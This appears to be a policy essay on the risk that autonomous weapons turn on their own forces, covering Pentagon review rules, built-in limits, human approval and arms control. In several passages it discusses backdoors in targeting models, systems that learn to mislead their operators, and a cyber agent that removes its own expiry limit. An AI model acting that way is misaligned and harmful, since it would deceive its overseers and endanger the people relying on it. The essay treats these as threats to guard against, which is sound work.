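Senior Pentagon officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the research chief for the first and the acquisition chief for the second.

On paper, these rules address mistakes well and takeovers to some extent, but they have large gaps. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", which a race could easily seem to create. A recent law does require the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver. The directive does not cover cyber weapons, unarmed platforms or software that does not count as a weapon system, so it leaves out much of the targeting and planning software that could misdirect weapons. It is also unclear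 how often the review has mattered. In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson said the department had not yet required any weapon to undergo it (Human Rights Watch, 2023). The 2012 version of the directive was then in force, with much the same review.

The presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the 2023 text within 90 days, by 3 September, and, according to CSIS, a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished the update. The 2023 text is the latest version known to be public, so it is probably still in force.

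Some members of Congress have asked about weapons that turn on their own side. Senator Gallego's office published six questions that he asked Secretary Pete Hegseth to answer by 26 June. In one, he asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous systems from firing on American troops. In another, he asked whether the department had assessed the possibility of an enemy causing such incidents to make allies withdraw access to their bases and airspace.

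A defence bill would also put some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A House committee's version would extend the directive to mission planning, a "big change" according to an analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Putting the rules into law would matter because Hegseth's "Barrier Removal Board" can waive the department's own policies but not a statute. The incident reports could also provide the failure counts that Hegseth did not ask for in his January memorandum.

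### Limits built into the weapon

No realistic amount of testing will rule out every failure, so designers also have to limit the damage a weapon can do if it turns on its own side. In his 2018 CNAS report, Danzig urged the Pentagon to design systems that fail less harmfully and recover more easily, and warned that it may be too late to add such features once an army depends on a technology.

| Limit | Where it helps most | Cost in battle |
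|---|---|---|
| Short endurance | Any physical weapon, whatever made it turn | Crews launch from closer to the enemy |
| Fixed area and time | Mistaken identity | The enemy can shelter just outside the area |
| Separate control of ammunition | Any weapon that needs reloading | Slower rearming under heavy attack |
| Several independent models | Flaws and backdoors in one model | Fewer enemies engaged, more upkeep |
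| Human units in reserve | Any cause, including ones nobody foresaw | Money, and soldiers' lives |

A drone that flies at 100 km/h for 30 minutes can reach anything within 50 km of its launch point, an area of about 7,900 square kilometres. Halving the battery capacity halves the distance and cuts the area to a quarter. This limit is unusually dependable because neither a hijacker nor a misaligned model can increase the battery's capacity. A cyber agent has no equivalent physical limit. Its makers can program an expiry date, but someone who alters the agent could remove it, as could an agent that alters itself.

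Limits on where and how long a weapon can operate make it less likely to encounter friendly forces. If a friendly patrol could reach the area within an hour but not within ten minutes, a drone that disarms itself after ten minutes is much safer than one that searches for an hour. The area limit relies on the drone's navigation signals, so an enemy who spoofs them could make it attack outside the area. A simple timer that is separate from the main software is harder to interfere with.

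Under separate control of ammunition, the people and software that direct a weapon do not decide when it can reload. If an armed ground robot carries a tenth of its usual ammunition, it can fire only a tenth as many shots before it has to return to a depot, where someone can refuse to rearm it. It also has to make ten times as many trips, which could be disastrous during a major attack. The depot's staff need information that doesn't come from the weapon's targeting software, because if they rely on that software and it is corrupted, they will keep loading the weapon. Designers can apply the same idea inside a weapon with a small circuit that allows a few shots, such as five, and then waits for a person to reset it.

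An army can use several independent models by giving different ones to different parts of its fleet, or by putting two in each weapon and letting it fire only when both identify an enemy. The weapon in the earlier example meets 4,000 friends for each enemy, wrongly attacks one friend in 10,000 and correctly attacks 90% of enemies. If it used two such models that shared only a tenth of their errors, both would mistake the same friend for an enemy about once in 100,000 friends. Friends would then make up about 5% of the weapon's targets, compared with 31% with one model. However, the weapon would attack only 81% of enemies (0.9 × 0.9) if the models missed enemies independently.

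An attacker would also have to plant a backdoor in both models and make them respond to the same signal. But two suppliers may well train their models on the same photographs or start from the same freely available model. If so, the models could share most of their errors, and the second would add cost but little protection.

Reserves matter most if many weapons turn at once because of a correlated failure. Lanchester's square law, a simple model of combat from 1916, gives a rough idea of how much loyal force an army needs. It predicts that the winner keeps the square root of the difference between the squares of the two sides' strengths. If 30% of an army's force turns and the other 70% defeats it, the army keeps √(0.7² − 0.3²), or about 63% of its original strength. It keeps about 45% if 40% turns, and nothing if half does. A real turning would probably be worse, because it would come as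 a surprise and start inside the army's own lines. The calculation suggests that no single AI model should run close to half of an army's fighting power. The rest of the force could also be automated, but soldiers are the only units certain not to share a flaw with the software.

### What human approval adds

The American directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve each strike. The Congressional Research Service explains that this judgment can mean deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon without controlling it by hand.

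Requiring human approval for every strike is useful because a person may know something that the sensors do not, such as that a friendly unit has just taken a village. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov dismissed a warning of American missiles. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that this could count as disobedience in a system that favoured protocol, and ask whether a military AI system would leave room for such a decision. Requiring approval from many people would also make a coup harder, since some of them might refuse.

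Operator approval takes time and needs a working link to the operator. An enemy can jam that link just as it can a recall link, so an army that insists on approval has to accept that many of its drones will do nothing.

Danzig's report describes keeping humans in the loop as "of little and declining benefit". Breaking Defense (2018) illustrates his doubts with the 2009 crash of an Air France airliner. Ice blocked the speed sensors over the Atlantic, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots stalled the aircraft, killing all 228 people on board. The pilots were professionals with a few minutes to recover, whereas many military operators are newly trained 18-year-olds or officers who change jobs too quickly to become experts, and their equipment is often hard to use.

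In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) describes automation bias, the tendency to trust what an automated system reports and to miss problems it doesn't flag. His main example is the near-boarding of a Chinese ship. He also cites *+972 Magazine*'s report that Israeli personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that picked out suspected Hamas members in Gaza, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time.

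Keating's other case is the American strike on a school in Minab on the first day of the Iran war, which killed more than 150 people, mostly children. He thinks outdated data was the likely cause, though the role of the Maven targeting system remains in dispute. American forces struck 1,000 targets that day. One person checking them without a break would have had less than 90 seconds for each. Many people must have shared the work, but checking whether a building's use has changed since its file was last updated can take far longer than 90 seconds.

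Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that there have always been bad intelligence officers who don't question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier for them to feel confident while seeing less of the source.

These cases show that people approve bad strikes, but not how many bad strikes people prevent. A mistaken attack that an operator stops rarely makes the news, and officials did eventually stop the Chinese ship operation. None of Keating's cases involved an attack on the side that owned the software. Operators might take more care if their own troops could be the victims, though the Patriot and Gettysburg shootdowns suggest that extra care is not always enough.

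Armies could measure how well their operators catch mistaken targets. Airports insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert and to see how many they notice. An army could add friendly vehicles to a queue of proposed targets in the same way, and block any real strike on them. An operator who approves everything would fail at the first planted vehicle. If an operator catches all of 30 planted vehicles, then by the rule of three their miss rate for such errors is below about 10%, with 95% confidence.

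Requiring an operator's approval guards against some causes of a weapon turning on its own side better than others. A confused drone will often show its operator a picture that looks wrong, which an alert operator may notice. But a system that someone has corrupted, or that has learned to mislead people, controls much of what the operator sees. In those cases, approval helps only if the operator has information from a separate source.

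### Whether rivals want each other's weapons under control

Danzig argued that the United States should also help its opponents control their systems, because an AI system or computer virus that someone else accidentally releases could become an American problem. He called for agreed reporting systems, shared controls, common contingency plans, norms and treaties. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that each country might even insist that its adversaries keep people in charge of their weapons. A country would only have to consider those people less dangerous than machines that pursue military objectives without compassion, even if it did not trust them.

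This shared interest is weakest for drones in wartime, since a government would benefit if a rival's drones bombed the rival's own airfield. It is stronger for drones in peacetime, when the rival might blame that government for the attack, and for cyber agents and nuclear warning software, whose failures could harm other countries too.

Rival states have promised each other before that they would keep control of their own weapons. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to maintain and improve their safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and to notify each other immediately of any accident that risked nuclear war. The agreement did not provide for inspections. Both governments signed because neither stood to gain from an accidental launch by the other.

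### What governments have agreed so far

The closest modern equivalent is a joint statement from November 2024, in which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is a political statement, with no inspections and no penalty for breaking it. It also does not rule out using AI in warning systems or to advise leaders before they decide.

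The United States issued a political declaration on military AI in November 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service, 58 states had endorsed it by November 2024, but China and Russia had not. It encourages states to make sure they can disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. This addresses the danger of a weapon turning on its owner more directly than most agreements do, but the declaration is not legally binding.

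Support for voluntary rules has since weakened. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at a February 2026 summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed a declaration of 20 principles. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine endorsed it, but the United States and China, which have the most advanced military AI, did not. The principles, which are not legally binding, include human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and thorough testing.

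The main attempt at binding rules is at the United Nations, where states have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so opposition from the United States, Russia and others was enough to block the mandate. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons.

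The parties instead told a group of government experts to draft an "instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, defended this as a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate. A group of seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had pressed for a binding protocol, and the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it. These states could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, but it would not bind governments that stayed out.

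The Geneva talks are mainly about protecting civilians and obeying the laws of war, but some of the proposed rules would also reduce the risk that weapons turn on their owners. Since 2021 the Red Cross has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot predict, and for limits on where, for how long and against what kinds of target other autonomous weapons may operate.

Britain has proposed a further agreement. In a speech on 30 November 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that people must always keep control of AI, and promised to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 is a useful place to try because it includes the United States, China and Russia. But no state has joined the compact yet,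 it concerns AI in general more than weapons, and G20 declarations are not normally legally binding.

### Why software is hard to inspect

Fujimoto and Benz, of the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, contrast AI with a problem that inspectors solved in the 1980s. A treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. Their warheads differed, so inspectors could tell the missiles apart by measuring the neutrons each gave off, without opening them.

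Nothing similar exists for a trained model. Even if inspectors could study one closely enough to check its safeguards, they might also learn how to trigger its flaws, and its owner could replace the model after they left.

Biological weapons may be a better comparison for military AI than missiles are. Fujimoto and Benz note that the Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation, partly because private companies do much of the research and most of it also has peaceful uses. They expect verification to be even harder for military AI.

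They conclude that AI researchers have to help lead work on arms control, because diplomats can't invent the missing technical tools. They want researchers to define which capabilities an agreement should prohibit, to develop ways for countries to check compliance without seeing each other's secrets, and to measure when people are losing influence over military decisions. One example they want to follow is the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons.

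Their most concrete suggestion is to monitor the computing power that countries use for military AI, since chips and electricity are physical things that inspectors can measure. They present the link between computing power and military risk as a hypothesis that still needs testing. The link seems plausible for large systems that plan campaigns or run cyber operations. Monitoring would do little about a small model that can run on a cheap chip inside a drone and confuses two kinds of truck.

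Researchers may also have less influence than the proposal needs. Many of the people who best understand frontier models work for companies that sell to armed forces, and others work on classified projects they can't discuss with foreign colleagues. But verification tools take years to develop, and governments that wanted an agreement today would have few reliable ways to check it.

### Whether restraint helps whoever cheats

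The usual objection to all such agreements is that states that cheat will gain an advantage over those that comply. Suppose a government gains 10 from secretly dropping a restraint if nobody notices and loses 30 if its rival finds out. On average, it gains from cheating whenever the chance of discovery is below 25%. Satellites make the chance of discovery much higher than that for a new field of missile silos, but it may be close to zero for a change in a drone's software.

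Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge that openness can expose weaknesses to an enemy, and that some scholars argue even successful arms control can make war more likely by upsetting a balance of power. They reply that these obstacles make the problem more urgent, which is true, but the obstacles remain. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026, even though warheads are far easier to count than AI models.

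The objection is strongest when a restraint slows a weapon down and the enemy can't see that the restraint is there. If only one side waits for human approval, the other side's drones may shoot first, and a government that suspects its enemy isn't waiting will stop waiting too. An unverified promise to require human approval for every strike would probably not last through the first weeks of a major war.

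The objection that a rival could secretly cheat is much weaker for restraints that mainly protect the state that adopts them. An army that uses two independent models, puts its drones on timers and keeps soldiers in reserve is less likely to lose to its own weapons, whatever its rival does. A rival that secretly skips these precautions will have cheaper or faster weapons, but will also take a greater risk that they turn on it. Governments can adopt such measures without a treaty, and have reason to keep them even if they learn that a rival has not adopted them.

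Some agreements also do little harm to a country that keeps them, even if the other side breaks them. A government that reports its own accidents over a hotline gives up some secrecy, but it may avoid retaliation from a rival that would otherwise mistake an accident for an attack. A nuclear power whose missiles can survive an attack loses almost nothing by letting only humans decide to launch, even if its rival falsely claims to do the same.
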